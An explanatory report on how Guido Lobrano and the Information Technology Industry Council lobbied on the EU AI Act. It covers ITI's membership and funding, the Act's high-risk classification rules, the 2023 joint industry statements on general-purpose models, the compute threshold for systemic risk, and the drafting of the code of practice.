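# Guido Lobrano and the Information Technology Industry Council on the EU AI Act

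## Who Guido Lobrano and ITI are, and how the AI Act works

Guido Lobrano is a lawyer and lobbyist who runs the Brussels office of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington-based trade association of technology companies. His office works on several laws, including the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. ITI has mainly tried to influence which uses of AI the Act covers, what it requires of companies that build large general-purpose models, and when its rules begin to apply.

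### Lobrano's career

Lobrano earned a law degree at the University of Sassari in Italy and an Erasmus diploma at the University of Vienna, then practised international and EU law at firms in the United States, France, Italy and Belgium. The Org's *Guido Lobrano*, a profile on a website of company organisation charts, gives the fullest account of what followed. Lobrano moved to BusinessEurope, the confederation of European industry, and became its deputy director for legal affairs, internal market and digital economy. The work there covered telecoms, e-commerce, antitrust, state aid and the long negotiation of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Of these, the GDPR is the closest precedent for the AI Act, because both laws bind companies outside Europe that do business there and set maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover.

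ITI hired Lobrano in October 2017 to open its first European office. His first title was senior director of global policy in Europe, according to the Benton Institute's *DC tech trade association staffs up in Europe*. Dean Garfield, then ITI's chief executive, explained the hire by saying that the world was becoming more integrated, whatever American politicians were saying. ITI had already joined the EU's lobbying register in January 2015, and LobbyFacts' *ITI*, a page that republishes the register's data, lists 17 high-level meetings with the Commission before the office opened.

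Lobrano is currently ITI's Senior Vice President and Director General for Europe, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* of him. His portfolio includes AI alongside connectivity, cloud computing, competition, platform regulation and sustainability. Marco Leto Barone, a policy director, is the Brussels team's lead on AI. His work includes ITI's advocacy on AI and data in Europe, according to the Forum's *Speaker profile* of Leto Barone.

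### ITI's members and money

ITI began in Chicago in 1916 as an association of office-appliance manufacturers and took its present name in 1994. It had 80 member companies in June 2026, according to testimony to a US Senate committee by Mike Flynn, one of its senior vice presidents. Its members include chipmakers, frontier AI laboratories, cloud providers and application developers (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*).

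Several ITI members build general-purpose models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) named Google, OpenAI and Nvidia as members in September 2026, and Telecom Live's *AI safeguards* named Amazon and Apple earlier that year. Meta, Microsoft and IBM, which also build such models, were on ITI's member list in 2022. Siemens, Medtronic and Toyota were on the same list. Their membership matters for interpreting ITI's requests because companies that put AI inside medical devices or cars face a different problem under the AI Act from a laboratory that sells access to a model.

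Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was a member of ITI until September 2026. It left in a dispute over American export controls, after ITI asked Congress to drop three bills on chips and chipmaking tools from the annual defence bill. Anthropic supported all three. An ITI spokesperson told Axios that the association was defending a "broad consensus position" of its members. The dispute did not concern the EU, but it shows that ITI can describe a position as a consensus even when a prominent member rejects it.

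Members also supply most of ITI's money. ITI had revenue of $22.2 million in the year to November 2024, none of it from donations, according to the US tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Information Technology Industry Council Ltd*. AssociationExecs' *Information Technology Industry Council* attributes $17.3 million, or 78 percent, to membership dues and most of the rest to fees and investments. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* lists $250,000 in dues to ITI, of which the company counted $43,750 as lobbying.

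The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that also publishes on EU tech policy, is a separate organisation from ITI despite the similar name. ITIF's *Our supporters* lists "ITIC", apparently ITI, among those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, but this does not make an ITIF paper a statement of ITI's position.

### The entry in the EU Transparency Register

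The Transparency Register is the public database in which organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their interests, staff and spending. ITI's February 2024 entry, archived by LobbyFacts, covers December 2022 to November 2023, the busiest year of the AI Act negotiations. ITI declared lobbying costs of between €600,000 and €699,999 and 12 lobbyists, four working full-time and eight at a quarter of their time, equivalent to six full-time posts. It paid the consultancy Acumen Public Affairs between €25,000 and €49,999. ITI listed artificial intelligence among the EU files it targets, along with privacy, data flows, trade, competition, cybersecurity, taxation, standardisation and several others.

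These sums are small relative to both ITI's total spending and the industry's lobbying. ITI spent about $21 million that year, and its declared EU lobbying was a little over 3 percent of that. The digital industry as a whole declared €113 million in lobbying spending in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). ITI's largest members also lobby Brussels under their own names, and ITI's entry does not include that spending.

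The figures are best taken as ITI's own estimate of its size in Brussels, because registrants write their own declarations. *The EU’s lobby league table* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, calls the register "riddled with inaccurate data", though it is criticizing the register in general, not ITI.

### How the AI Act sorts uses of AI

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, without each member state having to pass its own law. It applies to any company that places an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, which is why an association in Washington has so much at stake. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or model and places it on the market. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system professionally, has lighter duties.

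The rules for an AI system depend on how it is used. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

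High-risk AI systems are legal but carry heavy conditions. The provider must run a risk-management process, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. It must then assess the system against these requirements before selling it. A system can become high-risk in two ways:

- Its use appears in Annex III, a list covering eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and border control. Such uses are high-risk in principle, though a provider can escape the category by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.
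- It is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under one of the EU product laws in Annex I. For products under Section A of that annex, such as medical devices and toys, the high-risk rules apply directly. For those under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, they work mainly through the sector's own law.

The Act also sets transparency duties. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and must mark synthetic content so that computers can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. Spam filters and video games fall under none of these categories, so their makers have almost no obligations under the Act.

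General-purpose AI models are hard to regulate by use, because the same model can draft a love letter or rank job applicants. The Act therefore covers them in a separate chapter, which was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Every provider of such a model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

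A single product can fall under both the Act's rules for general-purpose models and its rules for high-risk systems. Suppose a software firm builds a tool for screening job applications on top of another company's general-purpose model, and a bank buys the tool. The model's developer has duties under the general-purpose chapter. The software firm is the provider of a high-risk AI system and must document how the whole system behaves, including the model it did not build. The bank is a deployer and must have competent staff oversee the tool. ITI, whose members could include all three kinds of company, would naturally take an interest in how much information the developer must give the software firm and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

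### The original timetable

Lawmakers staggered the start of the rules over three years. The dates below are those in the text of 2024.

| Date | What was to start |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force, with no duties on companies yet |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty on companies to give staff a sufficient understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models; most penalties |
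| 2 August 2026 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses; transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex I products; duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a law to amend the Act and postpone parts of it.

### Where an association can act

An EU law takes years to make, and lobbying is often easiest early on, before anyone has committed to a text. The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and invited comments, then asked for more feedback after it issued the proposal in April 2021. LobbyFacts lists three meetings between ITI and the Commission on AI and other digital files in February 2021, two months before the proposal. One was with Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, and two were with the staffs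 of Ursula von der Leyen and Margrethe Vestager.

The proposal then went to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and each prepared its own version. At this stage, an association can send draft amendments to members of Parliament, who may formally propose them, and can brief ministries in the national capitals. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. Negotiators for the Parliament, Council and Commission then met privately in what is called the trilogue and reached a deal in December 2023. Outsiders have the least access during the trilogue, when a single changed word can benefit them most, so they tend to publish open letters and short lists of demands. The Parliament and the Council formally adopted the result in spring 2024.

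ITI's recorded meetings follow this calendar fairly closely. The only entry that mentions the AI Act by name is a meeting with Vestager's staff in October 2022. ITI met Jourová's staff about AI in November 2023, during the last weeks of the trilogue, and again in January 2024, before the final votes. But the list covers only meetings with commissioners, their personal staff and directors-general, so it leaves out any contact with the officials who draft the texts, members of Parliament or national governments. About eight of ITI's 61 listed meetings since 2015 also look like duplicates.

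Lobbying continues after adoption because much of the AI Act is too general to follow without further instructions. European standards bodies write harmonised standards, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply. Company engineers sit on the committees that draft these standards. For general-purpose models, independent experts drew up a code of practice with comments from industry and others, and it was published in July 2025. The Commission also issues guidelines on what the articles mean. Its guidelines on chatbots, deepfakes and AI-generated content came out less than two weeks before the original start date of the duties they explain. *AI Act, le linee guida sulla trasparenza* (Balocco, 2026) and *Più trasparenza per fornitori sistemi IA* (Cuomo, 2026) both reported on them on 20 July 2026. Late guidance like this gives industry an argument for delay, which it can make when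 lawmakers consider an amending law such as the omnibus.

### Personal, association and joint statements

ITI says in the register that it works through meetings, events and workshops, and through public papers, reports and letters. The meeting records give only a date and a subject, so ITI's requests can be identified only from the public texts, which provide evidence of different things.

Lobrano's interviews, signed articles and press release quotations show which arguments he was willing to make in public and how he put them. They are weak evidence of what he privately believed, because he was speaking as a paid representative of 80 companies. BusinessEurope's positions on AI don't help much either, since he left that organisation three and a half years before the Commission proposed the Act.

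ITI's position papers are the best evidence of what the association wanted, and often specify the article and the preferred wording. They show what members could agree on or at least tolerate, which can fall short of unanimity, as Anthropic's departure illustrates. An unsigned paper is weak evidence about Lobrano personally. With Leto Barone leading the work on AI, Lobrano may have drafted, edited or simply approved it.

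ITI signs joint statements with other associations. A signature shows that ITI endorsed the text, but not who wrote it, which demands ITI cared about most, or what ITI gave up to get the others to agree. A demand in a joint statement is therefore much safer to call an ITI priority if it also appears in ITI's own papers.

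## Which uses of AI to regulate, and how to fit with other countries' rules

### Lobrano's April 2021 article

Lobrano (2021) argued for a narrow AI law in *AI rules must help increase public trust*, written just before the Commission proposed one. He was responding to the 2020 white paper. Euractiv ran the article first, and European Business Review posted it on 21 April 2021, the day the Commission published its proposal.

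Lobrano complained that most of the debate was about how governments could eliminate every risk from AI, which he considered impossible because no society is free of risk. He argued that trying to do so also harms Europeans by delaying or preventing useful AI, and that people may underestimate this loss. His examples of where AI could help were treating chronic illness, addressing climate change and recovering from the pandemic, along with farming, construction, transport and finance. He did not estimate the size of the losses.

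None of this led Lobrano to oppose regulation. The article calls the white paper's focus on high-risk AI "certainly the right move". He worried that lawmakers would turn sensible criteria into "blanket classifications", so that every system used in, say, recruitment or finance would count as high-risk regardless of what it did. Duties meant for exceptional cases would then apply to uses that pose little threat to anyone's rights. Sectoral rules, which differ from country to country, already covered many of those uses.

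Lobrano wanted the law to leave some room for self-regulation through agreed benchmarks, and for mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's tests and certificates, because AI supply chains cross many borders. He also asked governments to spend money on skills, so that the public can trust AI on the basis of evidence.

People who agree that risk depends on context can still disagree about who should judge the context. A list of uses is crude, but a company can read it before building anything and a regulator can check it quickly. A case-by-case test catches fewer harmless products, but someone has to apply it, and the company selling the product has an interest in the answer. The question of who should judge, which Lobrano's article leaves open, became one of the main disputes over the high-risk rules.

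### ITI's requests during the negotiations

A search found no submission by ITI alone on the 2021 proposal, although ITI may well have filed one. *ITI Comments to the Revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2022) is the closest ITI paper, but it only mentions AI and concerns compensation for damage caused by defective products. The evidence on the definition of AI, Annex III and the division of duties therefore comes from two joint statements. ITI and 13 other associations signed the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) in February, while the Parliament was preparing its version. ITI and 14 others signed the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) in September, during the trilogue.

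Industry got more or less the definition of AI it asked for. The 2021 proposal covered software built with any technique on an annexed list, which included machine learning, logic-based systems, statistical methods and optimisation. That was broad enough to include some ordinary business software. The February 2023 statement asked for a definition that excluded "non-AI tools" and was in line with the work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

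Article 3(1) of the final Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition is almost identical to the OECD's, as quoted by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and human rights groups. The Act's preamble adds that the definition excludes software that runs only on rules written by people. It's hard to credit the joint statement with this change, because the Council had already narrowed the definition in December 2022.

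Both statements called for limiting Annex III to "truly high-risk" uses, but neither named a use that should come off the list. Lawmakers dropped the Parliament's plan to list the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, but they added the pricing of life and health insurance. That addition was presumably unwelcome to Insurance Europe, one of ITI's co-signatories in February.

The February signatories also wanted responsibilities allocated "properly" along the value chain, with freedom to settle them by contract. This is vague enough for a model developer and a carmaker to sign while hoping for opposite results. The September 2023 statement was more specific: developers of general-purpose systems should be able to forbid high-risk uses. (It also objected to regulating such systems apart from their uses.)

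Article 25 of the Act contains a version of that request. A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then supply information and technical help, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

A developer probably can't rely on this while advertising its product for every purpose. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026, as the law firm Legance reported in *EU Commission launches consultation on draft guidelines for high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission also looks at how a provider presents a system, according to a summary by another law firm, ADVANT Nctm, *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. If the sales material and instructions suggest that the system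 suits any context, without clearly defining the permitted uses or excluding high-risk ones, its intended purpose may include high-risk uses.

Some duties moved towards deployers. Smuha explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that public authorities that use high-risk systems, and organisations that use them to assess creditworthiness or set insurance prices, must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. The 2021 proposal did not require this.

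### A CV converter under the two texts

The largest change to the high-risk rules is the exemption in Article 6(3), and a simple recruitment tool shows how it works. Suppose a firm sells software that puts CVs into a common format. The software does not rank or reject anyone, and a recruiter reads every CV.

Under the 2021 proposal, a system on the Annex III list was high-risk, with no exemption for minor tasks. The list included AI intended for recruitment, "notably" for advertising vacancies, screening applications and evaluating candidates. A lawyer might have argued that reformatting is not recruitment, but a cautious firm would have assumed that all the high-risk duties applied.

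Under the final text, the firm has to work through several questions:

1. Is the tool an AI system? If programmers wrote fixed rules for moving text from one place to another, it isn't, and the Act does not apply. If a language model interprets each CV, it is.
2. Is its use on the Annex III list? Recruitment is, including the analysis and filtering of applications.
3. Does it pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights? Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does not, provided it meets at least one of four conditions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, which describes the CV converter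 almost exactly.
4. Does it profile people? If so, it is always high-risk and the exemption is unavailable.

Profiling, which the Act defines by reference to the GDPR, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or reliability. Copying "nine years as a nurse" into a field for experience does not evaluate the applicant. But if the firm adds a score that predicts how well each applicant would do the job, the tool is profiling applicants and is high-risk, even if it still reformats CVs and the recruiter ignores the score.

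| Version of the tool | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules move text into a template | Arguably high-risk | Outside the Act |
| A language model fills in the template | Probably high-risk | Exempt, if the provider documents and registers its assessment |
| The model also predicts job performance | High-risk | High-risk, because it profiles applicants |

Some cases between the last two rows are harder to classify. A tool that reads a career history and labels the applicant "senior" may be summarising the CV or evaluating the person, depending on how it arrives at the label.

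The exemption addresses much of Lobrano's objection to blanket classification, because a system is no longer high-risk simply because its use is listed. The profiling rule is still a blanket classification, though, because it applies however little the profile affects the final decision.

### Who decides that a system is exempt

The provider makes the first decision and does not need anyone's permission. It must document its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show the documentation to national authorities if they ask.

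In September 2023, during the trilogue, EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, and more than a hundred other groups asked lawmakers to remove this exemption and return to the Commission's approach, because the exemption would let companies decide whether the law applied to them. A careless or dishonest provider would have an incentive to call its system low-risk, and a rejected job applicant would be unlikely to find out. EDRi had already called for stronger protection of fundamental rights in its *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), before the exemption existed.

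The published replies came from other associations. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), which represents technology companies in Europe, supported the "significant risk" test but opposed the Parliament's plan to make providers notify an authority when they relied on it. It argued that notification would cause uncertainty and delay, and that documentation could replace it. DOT Europe (2023), an association of internet companies, wanted profiling to count as high-risk only when it had significant legal effects on people. Lawmakers largely accepted DIGITALEUROPE's request and refused DOT Europe's. A search found no ITI text on either point.

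The objection is strong, but most providers of Annex III systems also check their own compliance with the high-risk rules, without an outside inspector. The difference is that an exempt provider does not have to follow those rules.

The public database is important because an authority has to notice a system before it can reclassify it or fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules. In the omnibus, the Commission proposed dropping registration for exempt systems, but the 2026 deal restored the duty to register, as ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market* reported.

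Judging context also makes the law more complicated. Bertolini et al. compare classifying a system under Article 6 to the riddle of the Sphinx, because a developer has to combine the list, the exemption, the profiling rule, the provider's own declaration and EU product law. Some of the complexity that industry groups often complain about comes from the flexibility they requested.

### Mutual recognition and the transatlantic argument

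Mutual recognition, which Lobrano hoped for, has made little progress. The Act lets testing bodies outside the EU certify systems for the European market only if the EU has an agreement with their country. Such an agreement could spare an American manufacturer of medical devices from paying for similar tests twice, but it would matter little to the maker of a CV tool, who needs no outside certificate.

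The EU-US trade deal of July 2025 raised expectations that the two sides would recognise each other's standards, but the August joint statement did not mention mutual recognition, according to Brussels Signal's *Addressing DMA and DSA issues would aid EU and US* (2025). Even in cybersecurity, DIGITALEUROPE was still calling for progress on a mutual recognition agreement, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges stronger EU-US digital cooperation* (May 2026).

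Different definitions of AI add to the problem. The law firm White & Case notes that Canada, Britain, Japan and several American states have each proposed their own, and that international companies may have to meet the "highest common denominator". This supports Lobrano's case for convergence, although the EU can hardly align its law with American rules that differ from state to state.

A search found no statement by Lobrano on the AI Act from 2025 or 2026. ITI's later arguments appear in testimony by his colleague Flynn and in joint letters, mostly for American readers. In June 2026 Flynn urged the US government to seek an end to duplicative foreign certification where international certifications already exist, but did not single out the AI Act. Flynn also told senators that worldwide adoption of American AI was critical to American economic and national security. In 2021 Lobrano had defended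 adoption by pointing to its benefits for European citizens. Adoption could do both, but a European lawmaker worried about dependence on American suppliers would find Flynn's argument much less reassuring.

Two joint texts from early 2023 contrast more sharply. On 23 February ITI and its co-signatories told the Parliament that the Act was "a momentous opportunity for Europe to lead". Thirteen days later ITI signed a letter with other American associations, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), which listed provisions of the AI Act among "discriminatory measures" that the EU should not adopt. ITI could consistently support the Act and oppose parts of it, but someone who read only the first text would not have learned how strongly ITI was willing to object to those parts.

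The charge of discrimination is weak against the high-risk rules. These rules depend on what a system does, so a company in Berlin selling a recruitment tool has the same duties as one in Boston. The charge is stronger against the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, because the companies that meet its size thresholds are mostly American.

In July 2025, nine associations asked President Trump to secure commitments against "discriminatory" EU digital rules. They complained about the AI Act, among other laws, in a letter published by the NFTC (2025), a trade group for American exporters. At least five of the nine had signed the 2023 letter with ITI, but ITI did not sign this one. It may have disagreed with the letter or just chosen different tactics.

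### Does the Act reduce adoption or investment?

ITI has continued to support the competitiveness case through joint statements. On 10 April 2026 fifteen associations called for rapid agreement on an omnibus "focused on simplification", according to Agence Europe's *Europe's digital industry still hopes to influence negotiations*. BSA, a software trade association, lists ITI among the signatories. But neither Lobrano's article nor the two 2023 statements on the Act give a figure for adoption or investment lost because of it.

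Other associations offer numbers, mostly about costs. *AI Act Simplification* (2025), by Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, cites a 2024 Bitkom survey in which 69 percent of companies in Germany said they needed help with the Act. The survey is decent evidence that companies found the law confusing, but it does not show that they gave up on AI.

DIGITALEUROPE estimates that the rules would cost a firm of about 50 employees developing an AI-based product €320,000 to €600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. The initial cost, €6,400 to €12,000 per employee, could plausibly stop a small firm from launching a product. But this is a forecast by an interested party, and it concerns high-risk products, so it is of little use for judging costs at the many firms whose AI falls outside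 that category. Large companies, including many of ITI's members, can also bear such costs more easily because they can spread them over more sales.

Timing is a bigger problem for measuring the Act's effect. Lazaro Cabrera (2025) points out in *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* that Mario Draghi named the Act as a barrier in his report on European competitiveness about a month after it entered into force. No company had any duties under it yet. Under the 2026 deal, the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Companies may already have cancelled products because they expect the rules. That would be a real loss, but showing it would require evidence about those decisions.

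Meyers (2025) notes in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that the EU passed laws on digital competition, online safety and cybersecurity in the same period as the Act. A general fall in technology investment would therefore not show which law caused it. A better test would compare investment in listed uses, such as recruitment, with investment in unlisted ones, inside and outside the EU, before and after 2021.

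The opposite claim has similar gaps. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that strong regulation has often helped innovation, with pharmaceuticals and aviation among its examples. People are more willing to fly when they trust the aircraft, and something similar may be true of AI, but this analogy can't show that the AI Act's duties are worth their cost. Bertelsmann Stiftung's study of the Act's burdens, *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025), recommends more precise rules over deregulation, which is fairly close to what Lobrano asked for in 2021.

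## General-purpose AI models: the 2023 negotiations and the code of practice

### How the dispute began

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so a firm that built a recruitment tool on another company's model would have had most of the duties for high-risk systems, even for faults that came from the model.

The dispute over general-purpose AI began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed that providers of general-purpose AI meet several of the requirements for high-risk systems, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. ChatGPT still often gets the credit for changing lawmakers' minds, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of such systems surprised lawmakers. After ChatGPT's release, the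 Parliament went further than France had and proposed separate duties for foundation models, whatever people used them for.

Ten industry associations led by BSA had objected to the French plan in September 2022. They gave the example of a developer who sells a tool for extracting information from documents, from university transcripts to government forms, that customers adapt to their own needs. They argued that the developer would have to assess the risks in every sector where a customer might use the tool, even though most uses would be harmless. BSA's announcement (2022) did not name the ten associations, and Tech Monitor did not name all of them, so the statement cannot safely be attributed to ITI.

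ITI did sign the joint statement of September 2023, which also opposed regulating general-purpose systems separately from their uses. CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of another technology trade association, led the effort and warned in its press release, *AI Act* (2023), that strict requirements for the "basic building blocks" of AI would soon be out of date.

### The case for regulating the models themselves

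Many researchers thought that regulating only the uses of AI would leave out the most important company. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna and others argued in a policy brief that general-purpose AI carries serious risks of its own and that the Act must not exempt it. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published the brief, and more than 50 people and institutions endorsed it.

The argument depends on who can fix a problem. A company that rents access to a model usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. If the model underrates women's CVs, every recruitment tool built on it may have the same fault. The developer could fix the model once for everybody, while each toolmaker can only work around the fault in its own product.

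Some dangers also don't belong to any listed use. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack is not using it for recruitment, credit scoring or anything else in Annex III, so a law about high-risk uses would not cover the model that gave the help. This is a serious problem for the position ITI signed in September 2023. It matters much less for the document-reading tool, whose risks depend almost entirely on what customers do with it.

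Adam Leon Smith, who represented British industry in the group working on EU standards for AI, told Tech Monitor that the risk is arguably greater when customers use a component in ways its developer did not foresee. He also thought the industry exaggerated the burden, because the draft let developers avoid it by adding a usage limitation to their instructions. That is a fair reply to the complaint about burden, but if a line or two of text was enough to avoid the duties, they would not have protected people very well.

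### The joint statement of 27 November 2023

ITI signed another joint statement on 27 November 2023 with BSA, CCIA, DOT Europe, the Developers Alliance and eco, a German internet industry association. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council met that day and made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest member states, were resisting binding rules for these models and preferred codes of conduct, and the six associations were pushing in the same direction.

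All six described themselves as representing the information technology sector. The carmakers, insurers and medical device makers who joined ITI in the February 2023 statement did not sign this one. They may not have been asked, but companies that mostly buy AI models also have less reason to oppose duties on the companies that build them.

The associations' broadest objection was that rules for models break with technology neutrality, the principle that a law should treat products according to their risk and not the technique they use. By this principle, a bank's credit-scoring system should face the same rules whether it runs on a language model or on older statistical methods. The final Act does apply the same high-risk rules in both cases, and it places additional duties on the language model's developer. The principle is harder to apply when the risk comes from the range of things the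 technology can do, as with a model that can help with both coding and hacking.

They also objected to plans to single out "highly capable" or "high impact" models using criteria "not clearly linked to the level of risk". They argued that any technical measure should rest on a thorough assessment of the scientific consensus and on consultation with industry, academics and civil society, but did not suggest one themselves.

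The last objection concerned copyright. Under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out. The associations considered this enough and argued that further copyright duties did not belong in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights. They also complained that nobody had assessed the impact of such a late addition.

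The statement was more conciliatory than the one from September. The signatories no longer asked lawmakers to cover models only in high-risk applications, and instead discussed how to design "any obligations" for foundation models. They wanted a "co-regulatory process", in which companies and outside experts would help work out the rules, and they wanted the rules to take account of international work on the subject. They also asked for a formal mechanism for model providers to share information about capabilities and limitations with deployers. This would take model developers some effort and help the companies that use their models, so it suits an association like ITI, which has both among its members.

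### What the associations got

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, eleven days after the statement. The deal included the duties for all general-purpose models and the extra duties for models with systemic risk, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Political agreement on the AI Act*.

The associations lost on the main principle, since a provider has duties as soon as it places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if nobody uses the model for anything high-risk. But they got much of what they wanted in the design of those duties. Article 53 requires providers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, which is close to the mechanism in the November statement. Article 56 sets up codes of practice, a form of co-regulation. The September signatories had asked lawmakers to support open source, and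 open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

ITI should not get the credit for these results. France, Germany and Italy also wanted codes and had votes in the Council. Makers of AI products needed information from model developers, so they had their own reasons to ask for it.

The associations lost more clearly on copyright. Providers must have a policy for respecting opt-outs and publish a summary of the training content. The Act's preamble applies the copyright policy to models trained outside the EU too, so a company that trained its model in California is expected to respect European opt-outs if it wants to sell the model in Europe. The associations were therefore right that the Act would add to existing law. Rightsholders could reply that it was meant to, because an opt-out is of little use to a photographer who can't find out whether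 a company ignored it.

### Which models the threshold catches

A common rule of thumb gives a fairly good estimate of whether a model's training passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

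Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly four times the threshold. The same formula gives quite different answers for two other designs:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Over the threshold? |
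|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| A smaller model of the same type | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| A model with a trillion parameters that uses only a few of them at a time | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |

The last row partly supports the associations' complaint. A model of that design can be about as capable as one that took several times as much computing to train, but only the second exceeds the threshold. The threshold will also cover a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

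However, a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, whereas tests for dangerous abilities need a finished model and experts still disagree about how to run them. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of factors such as its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold itself. These provisions partly provide the link to actual risk that the associations wanted.

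### ITI and the drafting of the code

The Act does not specify which tests providers of the most capable models must run, and the code of practice was meant to supply such details. Its 13 authors wrote several drafts from September 2024, with comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The Commission opened a consultation on 30 July 2024 and gave people six weeks to respond, over the summer break. ITI first joined ten other associations in asking for at least two more weeks to collect their members' views, in CCIA Europe's *Joint Industry Request To Extend Deadline For Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Consultation* (2024). The request was reasonable, and a small charity with one policy officer would probably have wanted the extra time even more.

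ITI's objections to the content appear in EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), a joint statement that ITI and nine other associations issued that spring, shortly before the final version. They complained that the latest draft went beyond the Act, and gave these examples:

- mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments;
- complex notification and reporting requirements;
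- some of the copyright measures;
- unclear effects on companies that build products on the models.

They warned that such a code would create legal uncertainty and deter companies from signing, and asked for one that was "significantly simpler, less prescriptive and in line with the AI Act". Four of the associations, including ITI, used nearly the same words in a July 2026 letter, published by BSA, on another set of draft guidelines.

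The objection to third-party evaluators has some basis in the law. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but does not require outsiders to do it. The preamble presents internal and independent external testing as alternatives. The final code still asks for independent external evaluators in many cases, with exceptions such as when a provider searches for a qualified one and can't find one. This goes beyond what the Act requires, though people who think companies shouldn't assess their own models will find it sensible. The code is voluntary, however, and a provider may show compliance in another way.

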